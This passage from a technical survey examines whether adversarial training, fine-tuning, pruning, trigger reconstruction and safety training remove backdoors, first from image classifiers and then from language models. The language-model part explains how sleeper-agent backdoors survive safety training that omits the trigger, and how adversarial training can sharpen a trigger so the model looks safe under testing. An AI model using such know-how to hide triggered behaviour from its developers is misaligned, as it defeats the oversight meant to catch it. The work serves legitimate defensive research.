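To see why this works, suppose the defender accepts a classifier that has learned the backdoor. With enough training data, its low robust error also holds for new clean inputs. The trigger $T$ is one of the changes in $\mathcal{F}$, so for almost every new input $x$ from the source class, with true label $y$,

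$$h(T(x)) = y.$$

But if the classifier has also fitted enough poisoned examples, then for almost every such input

$$h(T(x)) = y_t,$$

where $y_t$ is the target label. Since $y$ and $y_t$ differ, both can't be true. The spare capacity that lets an attacker add a rule in ordinary training doesn't help here, because the added rule conflicts with what robust training requires on clean inputs. If there are too few poisoned examples to raise $R$ noticeably, the defender may accept a classifier that gets them wrong according to their false labels, but that classifier has no backdoor.

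The proof assumes that the set of possible classifiers is simple enough for low robust error on the training data to carry over to new data. It also assumes that the defender can find the lowest robust error exactly, which may be computationally infeasible. Manoj and Blum acknowledge that their MNIST experiment may not meet these conditions. They approximate the worst change with projected gradient descent, searching over all small pixel changes, not only possible triggers.

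They also prove that learning a robust classifier from poisoned data requires about as much data as finding and deleting the poisoned examples. One direction of the proof gives a procedure for cleaning the data. The defender splits the training set into two random halves, trains a robust classifier on each, and deletes the examples in each half that the other half's classifier gets wrong. The defender can then train a final classifier on the remaining examples. The guarantee covers poison fractions up to one sixth, but it requires a training method that already tolerates twice the actual poison fraction.

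### Larger budgets and other perturbations

In *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training against Backdoor Attacks*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2022) varied both the size and the kind of perturbation used in training. In a clean-label attack on CIFAR-10, they put a 3-by-3-pixel checkerboard on 0.5% of the training images. As the perturbation budget grew, the backdoor at first became more reliable, as in Weng and colleagues' experiments. At a budget of 12/255, the attack success rate was 100% and clean accuracy was about 80%. At 16/255, the attack success rate was close to zero, but clean accuracy had fallen to about 70%.

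Gao and colleagues conclude that the earlier finding was incomplete because it ignored the budget. A defender can remove the backdoor by raising the budget far enough, but raising it too little leaves a stronger backdoor and a less accurate model. Defenders who don't know the trigger also can't measure the ASR, so they can't tell whether their budget is past the point where the ASR peaks.

Changing the kind of perturbation was much cheaper. Spatial adversarial training moves pixels slightly instead of changing their brightness, and chooses the movements that make the image hardest to classify. Gao and colleagues also compared worst-case perturbations with random ones that cost about the same clean accuracy:

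| Trigger | Training | Clean accuracy | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Ordinary | 94.8% | 100% |
| Patch | Random warps | 83.7% | 45.0% |
| Patch | Worst-case warps | 84.2% | 3.0% |
| Blended picture | Ordinary | 94.5% | 98.5% |
| Blended picture | Random noise | 86.9% | 56.9% |
| Blended picture | Worst-case pixel changes, up to 4/255 | 87.2% | 4.6% |

Without a defense, the patch trigger's attack success rate of 100% is surprisingly high for 0.5% clean-label poisoning, since Weng and colleagues reached only 64.1% with ten times as much poisoned data. This comparison may therefore use false labels, although the general description of the tests describes them as clean-label.

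Gao and colleagues suggest that the warps work because they distort the patch. For example, shifting a checkerboard by half a pixel averages each black square with a white neighbour and turns the pattern grey. This changes those pixels by more than 120 brightness levels, far more than a budget of 16 allows. Moving the whole patch would probably be less effective, since Li and colleagues' networks learned to respond to triggers that shifted during training. The warps can break up the pattern itself, so a network that relies on it keeps making errors during training.

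When the trigger was a picture blended into the whole image, warps alone reduced the ASR only to about 80%. Small changes in brightness worked better, probably because this trigger changes each pixel only a little. If the picture shifts each pixel by 10 levels, a budget of 4 levels per pixel can undo 40% of the shift, but the same budget can undo only about 3% of a patch that shifts its pixels by 128 levels.

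### Combining the two kinds of perturbation

A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose in advance between adversarial training with warps and with pixel changes, so Gao and colleagues combined worst-case warps with pixel changes of up to 2/255. They tested the combination on seven attacks, including dirty-label patches, a clean-label patch attack, blended pictures and the warping trigger WaNet. On CIFAR-10, the average attack success rate fell from 97.2% to 2.4%, and no attack's rate stayed above 6%. Average clean accuracy also fell, from 94.4% to 81.6%.

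Clean accuracy fell more on CIFAR-100, from 75.9% to 56.2%. The average attack success rate was 5.5%, but a blended random pattern still worked 22.9% of the time.

The other defences Gao and colleagues tried without extra clean data were less reliable. Li and colleagues' anti-backdoor learning, which sets aside images that the network learns early, removed some backdoors completely but left others almost intact, with an average ASR of 61.2% on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues reported much better results with 10% of the images poisoned. Gao and colleagues poisoned only 1% for the patch attacks, which may have made the poisoned images harder to pick out, and they also changed the method's loss threshold.

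They also tried to design an attack against their own defence by optimizing the poisoned images against an adversarially trained network. The attack succeeded less than 3% of the time against adversarial training with a budget of 8/255. But it was also weak against ordinary training, where its success rate rose from 1.7% to 25.1% to 48.7% as the attacker's budget grew from 4/255 to 16/255. Its failure against adversarial training is therefore poor evidence that a better attack would also fail.

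### Why the results differ

The two-coordinate example shows why the trigger's size matters. The clean points are $(1,0)$ with label $+1$ and $(-1,0)$ with label $-1$, and the poisoned point is $(1,2)$ with label $-1$. A perturbation may change each coordinate by at most $\varepsilon$, so adversarial training requires the classifier to give each example's label to every point in the square of radius $\varepsilon$ around it.

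The squares around $(1,0)$ and $(1,2)$ first touch when the budget, which is their radius, reaches 1. They meet at $(1,1)$. Below that budget, no input has to have both labels, so a flexible enough model can label every square correctly and keep the backdoor. The linear model with weights $(1,-1)$ does this for any budget below 0.5. At a budget of 1, the squares around the two clean points also touch, at $(0,0)$. A budget large enough to rule out this backdoor would therefore make the ordinary task impossible too.

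A fainter trigger changes this. If the poisoned point is $(1, 0.6)$, its square meets the one around $(1,0)$ at radius 0.3, long before the clean squares meet. At radius 0.6, the square around $(1,0)$ contains the poisoned point itself. Manoj and Blum's experiment is like the radius 0.6 case, because their perturbation budget was as large as the trigger.

Once the regions overlap this much, the model learns whichever label has more examples. Suppose the training set contains 95 clean copies of $(1,0)$ and 5 poisoned ones. A model that ignores the trigger gets the 5 poisoned examples wrong, while a model with the backdoor gets the 95 clean ones wrong, because the adversarial perturbation can add the trigger to each of them. Adversarial training therefore favours the model without the backdoor.

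The conflict depends on false labels. With clean-label poisoning, the poisoned point would be $(-1, 0.6)$ with its true label $-1$, so a model can fit both the clean and the poisoned examples. But if the perturbation budget covers the trigger, training also includes $(1, 0.6)$ with the label $+1$, which discourages the model from relying on the trigger.

*Can Adversarial Training Be Manipulated By Non-Robust Features?* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2022) shows that changes to correctly labelled images can still be harder to counter. It studies an attack that slightly alters training images so that the network remains vulnerable to adversarial examples. Suppose a faint feature averages 0.1 in the direction of the correct label, and the attacker and the defender can each shift it by 0.2.

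If the attacker shifts the feature against the correct label, the feature's average becomes −0.1 and adversarial training learns to ignore it. If the attacker shifts it towards the correct label, the average becomes 0.3. Adversarial training can only cut this to 0.1, so the network relies on the feature as it would after ordinary training on clean data. In this model the defender needs a budget of 0.3. Tao and colleagues also prove that, for any data, a defense budget twice the attacker's is enough to protect against test-time perturbations as large as the attacker's changes.

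On CIFAR-10, with the attacker's and defender's perturbation budgets both at 8/255, the attack lowered accuracy on adversarial examples from 50.6% to 37.6%. Increasing the defender's budget to 14/255 raised that accuracy to 52.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 88.1% to 80.0%. The attack is only a partial model of a clean-label backdoor because it has no trigger and, in the main tests, alters the whole training set.

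The main results for adversarially trained networks can be set side by side:

| Trigger | Labels | Perturbations in training | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | True | Pixel changes up to 8/255 | 99.9% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | True | Pixel changes up to 12/255 | 100% |
| Patch, CIFAR-10 | True | Pixel changes up to 16/255 | Near 0% |
| Faint X, MNIST | False | Pixel changes as large as the trigger | 0–6% |
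| Blended picture, CIFAR-10 | False | Pixel changes up to 4/255 | 4.6% |
| Patches, CIFAR-10 | True or false | Warps and pixel changes up to 2/255 | 0.2–2.6% |

Most of these results depend more on whether the training perturbations can imitate or destroy the trigger than on the label type. Gao and colleagues found that pixel changes of up to 2/255, without warps, were ineffective against dirty-label patches, so false labels don't help the defender when the perturbations are far too small compared with the trigger.

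The exception is the clean-label patch that stops working at 16/255. The overlap of regions doesn't explain this result, because a change of 16 levels can't imitate or erase a checkerboard. Clean accuracy had already dropped by about 25 points, so the network may have been learning less of everything, but Gao and colleagues don't test this.

### Later tests

According to Głuch and colleagues, the literature finds that models trained to resist adversarial attacks may become more vulnerable to backdoors. Gao and colleagues' results show that this is too broad, and later tests are also mixed. *Generalization Bound and New Algorithm for Clean-Label Backdoor Attack* (2024) tried several clean-label attacks against six defences, including adversarial training with a budget of 8/255, and describes all the attacks as fragile. It adds that attackers could adapt their triggers to these defences. Weng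 and colleagues' patch succeeded almost every time at the same 8/255 budget.

*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* (2025) tested an attack called Grond, whose trigger is a kind of adversarial perturbation. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 made three network designs much more accurate on adversarial examples but didn't lower the attack success rate. If the perturbation budget used in training was large enough to cover Grond's trigger, then adversarial training can fail even when its perturbations can imitate the trigger. Tao and colleagues' analysis suggests this could happen because a perturbation that reinforces the correct label can survive adversarial training with an equal budget.

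No study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have repeated the patch experiments across a range of budgets. *A Geometric Approach to Problems in Optimization and Data Science* (2025) includes MNIST results, but they are Manoj and Blum's original figures.

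## Does fine-tuning remove a backdoor from an image classifier?

Someone who downloads a trained model can try to remove a backdoor by fine-tuning the model on a small set of clean images. In published tests, the results range from no effect to almost completely disabling the trigger. Even when the trigger stops working, the network can often relearn it from a few images, so a low attack success rate (ASR) doesn't prove that the backdoor is gone.

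### Why clean images may not reach the backdoor

The backdoored two-coordinate model has weights $w_1 = 1$ and $w_2 = -1$. A defender fine-tunes it on the clean points $(1,0)$ and $(-1,0)$ with their true labels. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to the trigger weight is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_2} = (w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 - y)\,x_2,$$

which is zero for every clean example, so the clean data leave $w_2$ where it is.

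Only weight decay, a routine setting that shrinks every weight slightly at each step, can still weaken the backdoor. With learning rate $\eta$ and decay $\lambda$, each step multiplies $w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. The point $(1,2)$ loses its wrong label once $w_2$ has shrunk to $-0.5$. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0005, this takes

$$\frac{\ln 2}{\eta\lambda} = \frac{0.693}{0.01\times 0.0005} \approx 139{,}000 \text{ steps}.$$

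A defender with 5% of CIFAR-10 has 2,500 images. Twenty passes through them in batches of 128 take about 400 steps, which would shrink $w_2$ by 0.2%.

Training on a triggered image with its true label weakens the backdoor much faster than weight decay does. The point $(1,2)$ with label $+1$ has a score of $-1$, so the error is 2, and a single step moves $w_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.96$. Weight decay would need about 8,000 steps for the same change. After 17 steps on triggered images, the trigger no longer flips the label, provided clean examples keep $w_1$ near 1.

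Most defenders have no triggered images, but someone who holds the poisoned training set may be able to find them. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) describes retraining an MNIST network on poisoned images with corrected labels. The retraining removed the backdoor and converged after 14 passes, compared with 80 for a new network trained on the full dataset.

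### Stray variation and the learning rate

Clean photographs usually vary a little along the trigger. Suppose $x_2$ has a random stray value in clean inputs, with mean zero, standard deviation $\sigma$ and no relation to the label. The stray values make the clean scores noisy, so training now has a reason to reduce $w_2$. On average, each step multiplies it by $1-\eta(\lambda+\sigma^2)$. The approximate number of steps until the backdoor fails is:

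| Stray variation, $\sigma$ | Learning rate 0.01 | Learning rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 139,000 | 13,900 |
| 0.1 | 6,600 | 660 |
| 0.3 | 770 | 76 |

Of these six cases, only the one with the larger variation and the higher learning rate would finish within 400 steps. In a deep network, a high learning rate also disturbs the features the network uses for ordinary images, so the defender risks losing clean accuracy.

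Results for plain fine-tuning vary as widely as those in the table. Zhang and colleagues' network kept an ASR of 100% through 100 passes of clean training, whereas fine-tuning in Mu and colleagues' experiments lowered the average ASR to 14.5%. In *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024) tested CLIP, a model that classifies pictures by matching them with text. Fine-tuning it on clean data reduced the average ASR of four backdoors from 92.6% to 56.8%. These tests used different networks, data and training schedules, so we can't tell from them how much of the disagreement comes from the learning rate.

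*Fisher Information guided Purification against Backdoor Attacks* (2024) may explain why larger steps could help. It reports that backdoored networks end training in sharper minima than clean ones, meaning that small changes to the weights raise the loss more. Gradient descent with large steps can't settle in a very sharp minimum, so it might carry the network away from the backdoor. But this only works if the loss on clean images is sharp too. In the two-coordinate example without stray variation, that loss is flat along $w_2$, so a larger step only speeds up weight decay in that direction.

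### Pruning and distillation

Fine-Pruning switches off neurons that are inactive on clean images and then fine-tunes the rest. Its pruning step would remove the backdoor in the two-coordinate problem, because $x_2$ is inactive on all clean data and would be deleted together with $w_2$. The complete separation that protects the backdoor from clean fine-tuning also makes it easy to prune.

In Neural Attention Distillation (NAD), the defender fine-tunes a copy of the backdoored model on clean images and uses it as a teacher. The defender then trains the original model on the same images, with an extra penalty when its attention maps differ from the teacher's. An attention map shows how strongly a layer responds at each position in the image, summed over its channels. The defender hopes that the teacher responds less to the trigger and that matching its maps will weaken the original model's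 response too.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) looks for neurons that are easy to disturb. It rests on the observation that when the weights of a backdoored network change in the worst possible way, clean images tend to receive the target label. The defender gives each neuron $k$ a factor $m_k$ between 0 and 1 that scales its incoming weights. Leaving out the bias terms, the factors solve

$$\min_{m}\left[\alpha L(m\odot w) + (1-\alpha)\max_{|\delta_k|\le\varepsilon} L\big((m+\delta)\odot w\big)\right],$$

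where $L$ is the loss on clean images, $\odot$ multiplies each neuron's weights by its factor, and $\alpha$ balances ordinary accuracy against resistance to the disturbance $\delta$. Neurons whose factor ends up below a threshold are probably part of the backdoor, and the defender removes them.

Zhang and colleagues tried all three repairs on 14 backdoors in CIFAR-10 networks. Before repair, the networks' clean accuracy averaged 93.1%, and every backdoor had an attack success rate (ASR) above 94%.

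| Repair | Average clean accuracy | Backdoors with ASR below 10% | ASR of 10–25% | ASR above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | 90.9% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| NAD | 92.3% | 10 | 0 | 4 |
| ANP | 87.8% | 7 | 5 | 2 |

NAD reduces accuracy the least, but it fails on the same four backdoors as Fine-Pruning, leaving each with an ASR above 93%. ANP also fails to remove two of them, the reflection and the combination of ordinary features. It reduces the ASR to 0.9% for the stripes and to 21.7% for the noise generated for each image (LIRA).

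These results don't carry over reliably to other data. On traffic signs, NAD lowered the ASR of the generated noise from 100% to 0.02%, while ANP left that of the stripes at 86.2%. The fraction of poisoned images mattered less. For patch, blended-picture and warp triggers, the ASR after Fine-Pruning or NAD stayed below 6% whether the attacker poisoned 1%, 10% or 50%.

*Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense* (Min, Qin and colleagues, 2024) reports much better results from ANP, with clean accuracy averaging 93.7% and ASR averaging 1.5% across four backdoors on CIFAR-10. Min and colleagues tried a range of pruning thresholds and reported the best result, judged by both ASR and accuracy. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't choose the threshold this way. Min and colleagues also avoided poison fractions below 1%, because earlier work had found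 that most repairs struggle when the fraction is very small.

### Overlap with clean features can help or hurt

According to the calculation with stray values, clean fine-tuning should erase a backdoor faster if clean images vary along the trigger. This is consistent with Zhang and colleagues' theory, in which the backdoor is most resistant to fine-tuning when the clean and triggered gradients are perpendicular.

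Their experiments with NAD mostly had the opposite result. NAD reduced the ASR of an ordinary patch backdoor to 0.8%, but the patches that worked on only one source class, which had much smaller angles, kept ASRs of 12%, 43% and 12%. Training the network to be less confident of the target label also reduced the angle, from 79° to 66°, and raised the patch's ASR after NAD from 1.8% to 17.8%.

The two-coordinate example can produce either outcome, depending on whether the overlap agrees with the label. Suppose the clean points are $(1,-0.2)$ and $(-1,0.2)$, so that genuine members of the target class also have a little of the trigger feature. The backdoored model gives them scores of 1.2 and $-1.2$, slightly beyond their labels of 1 and $-1$. Fine-tuning until the scores match the labels changes the weights from $(1,-1)$ to about $(0.81,-0.96)$. The score of the triggered point $(1,2)$ goes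 from $-1$ to $-1.12$, so fine-tuning on clean data has made the backdoor slightly stronger.

Clean training may similarly preserve the ordinary features that a one-class backdoor relies on. This would explain why NAD is less effective against such backdoors, although Zhang and colleagues didn't test it. The angle can't be the only factor, because the stripes and the generated noise survived NAD on CIFAR-10 despite their large angles.

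### Reconstructing the trigger

A defender without the trigger can try to recover it from the model, and then use it like the correctly labelled triggered image in the calculation above. Neural Cleanse searches, for each possible label $t$, for the smallest patch that turns most images into that label. It describes the patch by a pattern $p$ and a mask $M$ that determines where the pattern replaces the image:

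$$\min_{M,p}\; \sum_i L\big(\theta,\,(1-M)\odot x_i + M\odot p,\; t\big) + \lambda\lVert M\rVert_1.$$

The last term penalizes large masks. If one label needs a much smaller mask than the others, Neural Cleanse treats that label as the backdoor's target. The defender adds the recovered pattern to clean images, keeps their true labels, and fine-tunes the network on them.

The method depends on first finding a suspicious label. In Zhang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, only 7 of the 14 backdoored models exceeded the usual threshold. Zhu and colleagues tried the full repair on seven backdoors. It lowered the ASR to between 0.7% and 2.8% for three of them. The ASR didn't change for the other four, including the blended picture and the warp, presumably because the search flagged no label and so the repair never began. The blended picture exceeded the threshold in one study but apparently went undetected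 in the other, so small differences in the attack or the search seem to matter.

I-BAU, a form of adversarial unlearning, skips the decision about which label is the target. It looks for one perturbation that does the most damage to all clean images at once and trains the network to resist it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le C}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} L(\theta, x_i+\delta, y_i).$$

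I-BAU uses a single perturbation $\delta$ shared across images, which is closer to a fixed trigger than the separate perturbations for each image in ordinary adversarial training and in Mu and colleagues' repair. I-BAU's weight updates also account for how the worst $\delta$ changes with the weights.

In the two-coordinate example, a shared perturbation of length up to $C$ adds $C^2\lVert w\rVert^2/2$ to the average loss on the two clean points, so it acts like weight decay of strength $C^2$. With $C = 0.5$, the decay is 500 times stronger than the one used earlier, and the trigger fails after about 370 steps instead of 139,000. The ordinary weight $w_1$ falls only to 0.8, so the clean labels stay correct.

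The method also works well on real networks. Min and colleagues report an average ASR of 2.9% after repair, while clean accuracy fell from 94.6% to 93.1%. In Zhu and colleagues' tests on seven backdoors, the average ASR fell from 98.3% to 6.8%, though it was still 26.8% for the blended-picture backdoor. The average ASR after NAD in the same comparison was 29.0%.

### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops the known trigger from working. Removal also takes away the internal mechanism behind it. The ASR can't distinguish them.

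Suppose a repair changes $w_2$ from $-1$ to $-0.49$. The point $(1,2)$ now has a score of 0.02, so the model labels it correctly and the ASR on this point is zero, as it would be if $w_2$ were zero. But a single training step on the poisoned point restores the backdoor, while a clean model needs 17 steps to learn it. An attacker could also flip the label without further training by raising the trigger from 2 to 2.1.

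Min and colleagues looked for this difference by retraining repaired networks. They used about 1,000 images for five passes, of which between 1 and 10 carried the trigger and the target label. As controls, they retrained a network that had never had a backdoor and one repaired with the true trigger and correct labels. The table gives averages over four backdoors on CIFAR-10:

| Network | Clean accuracy before retraining | ASR before retraining | ASR after retraining |
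|---|---|---|---|
| Never backdoored | 95.1% | 0.7% | 2.7% |
| Repaired with the true trigger | 93.5% | 1.3% | 2.2% |
| ANP | 93.7% | 1.5% | 83.9% |
| I-BAU | 93.1% | 2.9% | 98.3% |
| Repaired with a reconstructed trigger (BTI) | 92.6% | 1.5% | 92.1% |
| Feature shift tuning (FST) | 94.0% | 0.7% | 93.9% |

Feature shift tuning resets the final layer before fine-tuning. It has the lowest attack success rate (ASR) of the four practical repairs, yet the backdoor returns almost completely. We would expect this if the earlier layers still detect the trigger and only its connection to the target label is gone.

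The controls make this strong evidence that the repairs leave some trace of the backdoor. But the comparison depends on using very few triggered images. Min and colleagues used 5 images with the BadNets patch, and note that 10 would raise a clean network's ASR considerably. Repaired networks therefore need fewer examples to learn the backdoor than clean ones, but clean networks don't need many either.

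### How far a repair moves the network

To see why repair with the true trigger worked better, Min and colleagues mixed the weights of each repaired network with those of its backdoored original. Most repaired networks regained an attack success rate (ASR) above 20% by the time the original made up slightly more than half of the mix. But networks repaired with the true trigger kept a low ASR until the original made up over 80%.

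In the two-coordinate example, a model with $w_2 = 0$ would return to the decision boundary at an equal mix. A repair that lasts until 80% would need a positive $w_2$, which would make the trigger count against the target label. Training on the true trigger may therefore teach the network to counteract it as well as forget it. This is only a possible reading, because deep networks don't respond to mixed weights as simply as a linear model does.

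Min and colleagues' own repair, Path-Aware Minimization, tries to achieve the same effect with reconstructed triggers. At each step it moves temporarily from the current weights back towards the backdoored ones, calculates the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the current weights. Because the backdoor is stronger at the temporary point, training keeps countering it after the repaired network has begun to give correct answers. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy was 92.7%, and the average ASR was 2.2% after this repair and 4.6% after retraining. On Tiny ImageNet, the ASR after retraining averaged 7.5% and reached 14.3% for a faint pattern that differs for each image.

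An attacker usually can't retrain someone else's model, so Min and colleagues also looked for changes to triggered images that imitate the effect of retraining. These changes raised the ASR on repaired networks by about 66 percentage points on average and rarely worked on clean networks. However, an earlier version of the search had found changes that also worked on clean networks, so they added a penalty for fooling the network repaired with the true trigger, which stood in for a clean one. The low success rate on clean networks is partly due to this penalty, so it is weaker evidence than the retraining experiment.

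### Alternative triggers

Abad and colleagues tested removal by searching for alternative triggers, patterns that never appeared in training but activate the same backdoor. Their search changes each image within a fixed limit so that the network outputs the target label and its internal activations move along the backdoor direction. They ran the search on CIFAR-10 networks repaired with either NAD or BAN. BAN fine-tunes the network while adversarial noise disturbs its neurons, so it is related to ANP.

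| Original trigger | Original ASR after BAN | Alternative ASR after BAN | Original ASR after NAD | Alternative ASR after NAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets patch | 11.7% | 80.9% | 8.9% | 63.4% |
| Warp (WaNet) | 8.6% | 82.0% | 10.4% | 68.1% |
| Blended picture | 9.4% | 87.5% | 7.9% | 79.1% |
| Pattern that depends on the image | 21.1% | 74.2% | 10.4% | 85.0% |

After repair, most of the original triggers succeed at close to the 10% rate expected by chance, while the alternative triggers still work on most images. The paper's introduction gives a success rate above 90% for alternative triggers after repair, but none of these eight results is that high.

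Abad and colleagues conclude that the repairs suppress the trigger but leave the backdoor in place. However, their search might also find ordinary adversarial examples, which clean networks have too. They checked that the original triggers don't work on clean networks but don't report running the search on one, so it is unclear how many of the successful images use the backdoor.

The definition of the "backdoor region" includes every internal representation that the final layer assigns to the target label, so it doesn't separate images with the trigger from genuine photographs of the target class. Moving along the backdoor direction is more specific, but Karayalçin and colleagues' experiments showed that this direction can overlap with features of the target class.

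An ordinary attack aimed at the target label also worked without using the backdoor direction. Before any repair, with a budget of 8/255, it succeeded on 97% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the patch, the blended picture and the warp. Abad and colleagues take this as a sign that there are many ways to activate the backdoor, but one would expect the same result from ordinary adversarial examples.

The same doubt applies to their test of repair with the true trigger. Fine-tuning on triggered images with correct labels reduced the success of most original triggers to near chance, but alternative triggers often stayed highly effective. In Min and colleagues' experiments, networks repaired this way relearned the trigger about as slowly as clean networks. Both results could be true if the repair removes the backdoor and the search for alternative triggers then exploits other weaknesses.

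Abad and colleagues also fine-tuned networks on images that contained alternative triggers but had their true labels. Afterwards, new alternative triggers at a budget of 8/255 still worked on 95% to 99% of CIFAR-10 images for the same three backdoors. These rates are within about two percentage points of the ordinary attack's success rates before the fine-tuning. Brief training on a fixed set of perturbed images seems to have done little to protect the networks against new ones.

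### The same search on a clean network

Zhu and colleagues provide the missing comparison for a related search. They kept the original trigger and looked for one small change to it, the same for every image, that would make it work again. Each pixel could change by at most 5% of its range. The table gives the average success rates, with repaired networks averaged over several backdoors and six repairs:

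| Network and data | Never backdoored | Repaired |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 85.0% | 93.9% |
| ResNet-18, Tiny ImageNet | 39.8% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-18, traffic signs | 53.3% | 67.1% |
| VGG-19, CIFAR-10 | 68.8% | 85.2% |

On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, the search raised the attack success rate (ASR) of repaired networks by about 77 percentage points, but a clean network was nearly as vulnerable, with a difference of only 9 points. The gap between repaired and clean networks was 31 points on Tiny ImageNet, which is better evidence that the repairs left part of the backdoor in place.

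Abad and colleagues' search is even less constrained, because it can change each image differently. A clean network would probably often fail their test too. The 63% to 87% success rates after repair can't be compared directly with the 85% in Zhu and colleagues' control, because the networks and budgets differ, but they aren't clear evidence that a backdoor survived.

Zhu and colleagues also compared the networks' internal activations. They first picked out the neurons in the backdoored network that respond most to the trigger. For each layer $l$, they then measured how similar these neurons' activations on triggered images are in two networks. With $A$ for the backdoored network, $D$ for the repaired one and $C$ for a clean one, their backdoor existence coefficient over $N$ layers is

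$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{l=1}^{N}\frac{S^{(l)}_{D,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}}{S^{(l)}_{A,A}-S^{(l)}_{C,A}},$$

where $S$ is the similarity. The coefficient is 1 for the backdoored network and 0 for the clean one.

Repaired networks kept high coefficients even when the original trigger had almost stopped working. Feature shift tuning left a particularly high coefficient, which is consistent with how easily those networks relearned the trigger in Min and colleagues' tests. I-BAU left a relatively low one, but its networks relearned the trigger just as easily. For most attacks, searches for a modified trigger were also more successful when the coefficient was higher.

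The coefficient probably overstates how much of the backdoor remains. A repaired network starts from the backdoored network's weights, so many of its neurons will behave similarly even if they no longer affect the label. A separately trained clean network doesn't start from those weights. A fairer test would start with a clean network, plant a backdoor by fine-tuning and then repair it, so that all three networks share starting weights.

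## Do safety training and fine-tuning remove backdoors from language models?

Safety training teaches a language model to refuse harmful requests and otherwise behave as its developer wants. It can leave a backdoor almost intact if the training prompts don't contain the trigger. Training on prompts that contain the trigger is usually much better at removing the backdoor. In some recent experiments, removing one backdoor also disabled others whose triggers the defender didn't know.

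A backdoor in a language model can make it answer dangerous requests, insult the user or write insecure code, whereas one in an image classifier changes a label. The trigger can be a word, a writing style, a sentence structure or a combination of conditions, such as a stated year together with a request for code.

A style trigger's attack success rate (ASR) may overstate the effect of the backdoor, because rewriting a request probably gets past some refusals by itself. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors that make a model comply with harmful requests. It counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no typical refusal phrase. One of the triggers rewrites the request in Shakespearean English. The paper also tested models with other backdoors on requests rewritten in the style of the Bible. These models failed to refuse 72% to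 86% of the time, compared with 2% to 23% for the original wording, although nobody had trained them on Bible-style prompts. The paper doesn't report the same test on a model without a backdoor.

### Safety training without the trigger

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) is the standard reference for backdoors that survive safety training. *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues, 2026) cites it as showing that standard safety training can fail to remove backdoors entirely.

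Iwahana and colleagues ran a small test of the same kind. They fine-tuned backdoored versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on harmful requests paired with refusals, without using the trigger. They then tested 99 harmful requests, with and without it:

| Trigger | ASR before / after | Harmful requests not refused without the trigger, before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Random string | 83.8% / 57.6% | 5.1% / 3.0% |
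| Shakespearean style | 92.9% / 87.9% | 2.0% / 1.0% |
| Sentence structure | 77.8% / 24.2% | 3.0% / 1.0% |

A developer who tested the second model without its trigger would see it refuse 99% of harmful requests, even though it would still comply with most of them when the trigger was present.

Fine-tuning on ordinary data is just as unreliable. In *Removing the Needle in the Haystack*, Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026) planted six backdoors, each in a separate copy of Gemma-3-4B, and fine-tuned each copy on 100 clean prompts and answers. The average attack success rate fell from 99.5% to 69.3%, with a standard deviation of 42 points, so the result depended heavily on the backdoor. Bouger and colleagues continued training a backdoored Llama-3.1-8B on about 84 million tokens of clean text, and its backdoors kept working as before.

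A small calculation shows why the trigger's absence matters so much. Suppose the harmful behaviour has a score of $a$ on ordinary prompts and $a+b$ on triggered ones, and a score $s$ gives it the probability

$$\sigma(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-s}}.$$

With $a=-3$ and $b=5$, the model behaves harmfully on 5% of ordinary prompts and 88% of triggered ones. Safety training on ordinary prompts can change only $a$, because $b$ affects only triggered prompts. Each step lowers $a$ by an amount proportional to $\sigma(a)$, so the changes start small and shrink as the harmful behaviour becomes rarer.

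Training has to lower $a$ to $-5$ to bring the triggered rate down to 50%. At that point, the model behaves harmfully on only 0.7% of ordinary prompts. With small steps, this takes about 90 times as long as training on triggered prompts would. Most developers would stop long before that, because the model would already look safe.

### How training can sharpen the condition

Adversarial training for language models often means searching for prompts that produce harmful behaviour and training the model to respond safely to them. If the search finds only prompts that resemble the trigger, this training can make the backdoor more selective.

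Suppose a trigger has two parts, $A$ and $B$, each equal to 1 when present and 0 otherwise. The model behaves harmfully when the score

$$-1 + 2A + 2B$$

is positive. Either part alone gives a score of 1, so the backdoor also responds to incomplete triggers. The developer finds prompts with one part and trains the model to answer them safely. Each step lowers the constant and the weight of whichever part is present by the same amount. After equal training on both parts, the score might be

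$$-1.8 + 1.6A + 1.6B.$$

After training, either part of the trigger alone gives $-0.2$, so the prompts that revealed the backdoor to the developer no longer activate it. The full trigger still gives 1.4, so the backdoor remains.

Bullwinkel and colleagues found with their Microsoft scanner that language models respond to incomplete triggers. Kim and colleagues also had to make one of their backdoors more specific to its trigger before they could test defences on it. It was meant to make the model refuse ordinary requests when the trigger was present, but models trained on the original dataset often gave the same refusal without the trigger. They added ordinary answers, normal refusals of harmful requests, and copies of those harmful requests with the trigger to the dataset. Across all six Gemma backdoors, the target response then appeared on 99.5% of triggered prompts and 1.3% of untriggered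 ones.

The added examples trained the model not to produce the target response in certain cases, much as safety training does. However, the model trained on them together with the poisoned examples, which kept reinforcing the backdoor. The experiment therefore shows that counterexamples can narrow a trigger condition, but not how often later safety training does so.

### Perturbing activations instead of text

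To remove a backdoor with adversarial training on text, the defender has to find the trigger, or something close to it, among an enormous number of possible prompts. Latent adversarial training instead perturbs the model's internal activations, which may reproduce the trigger's effect on them even if the defender never finds the trigger.

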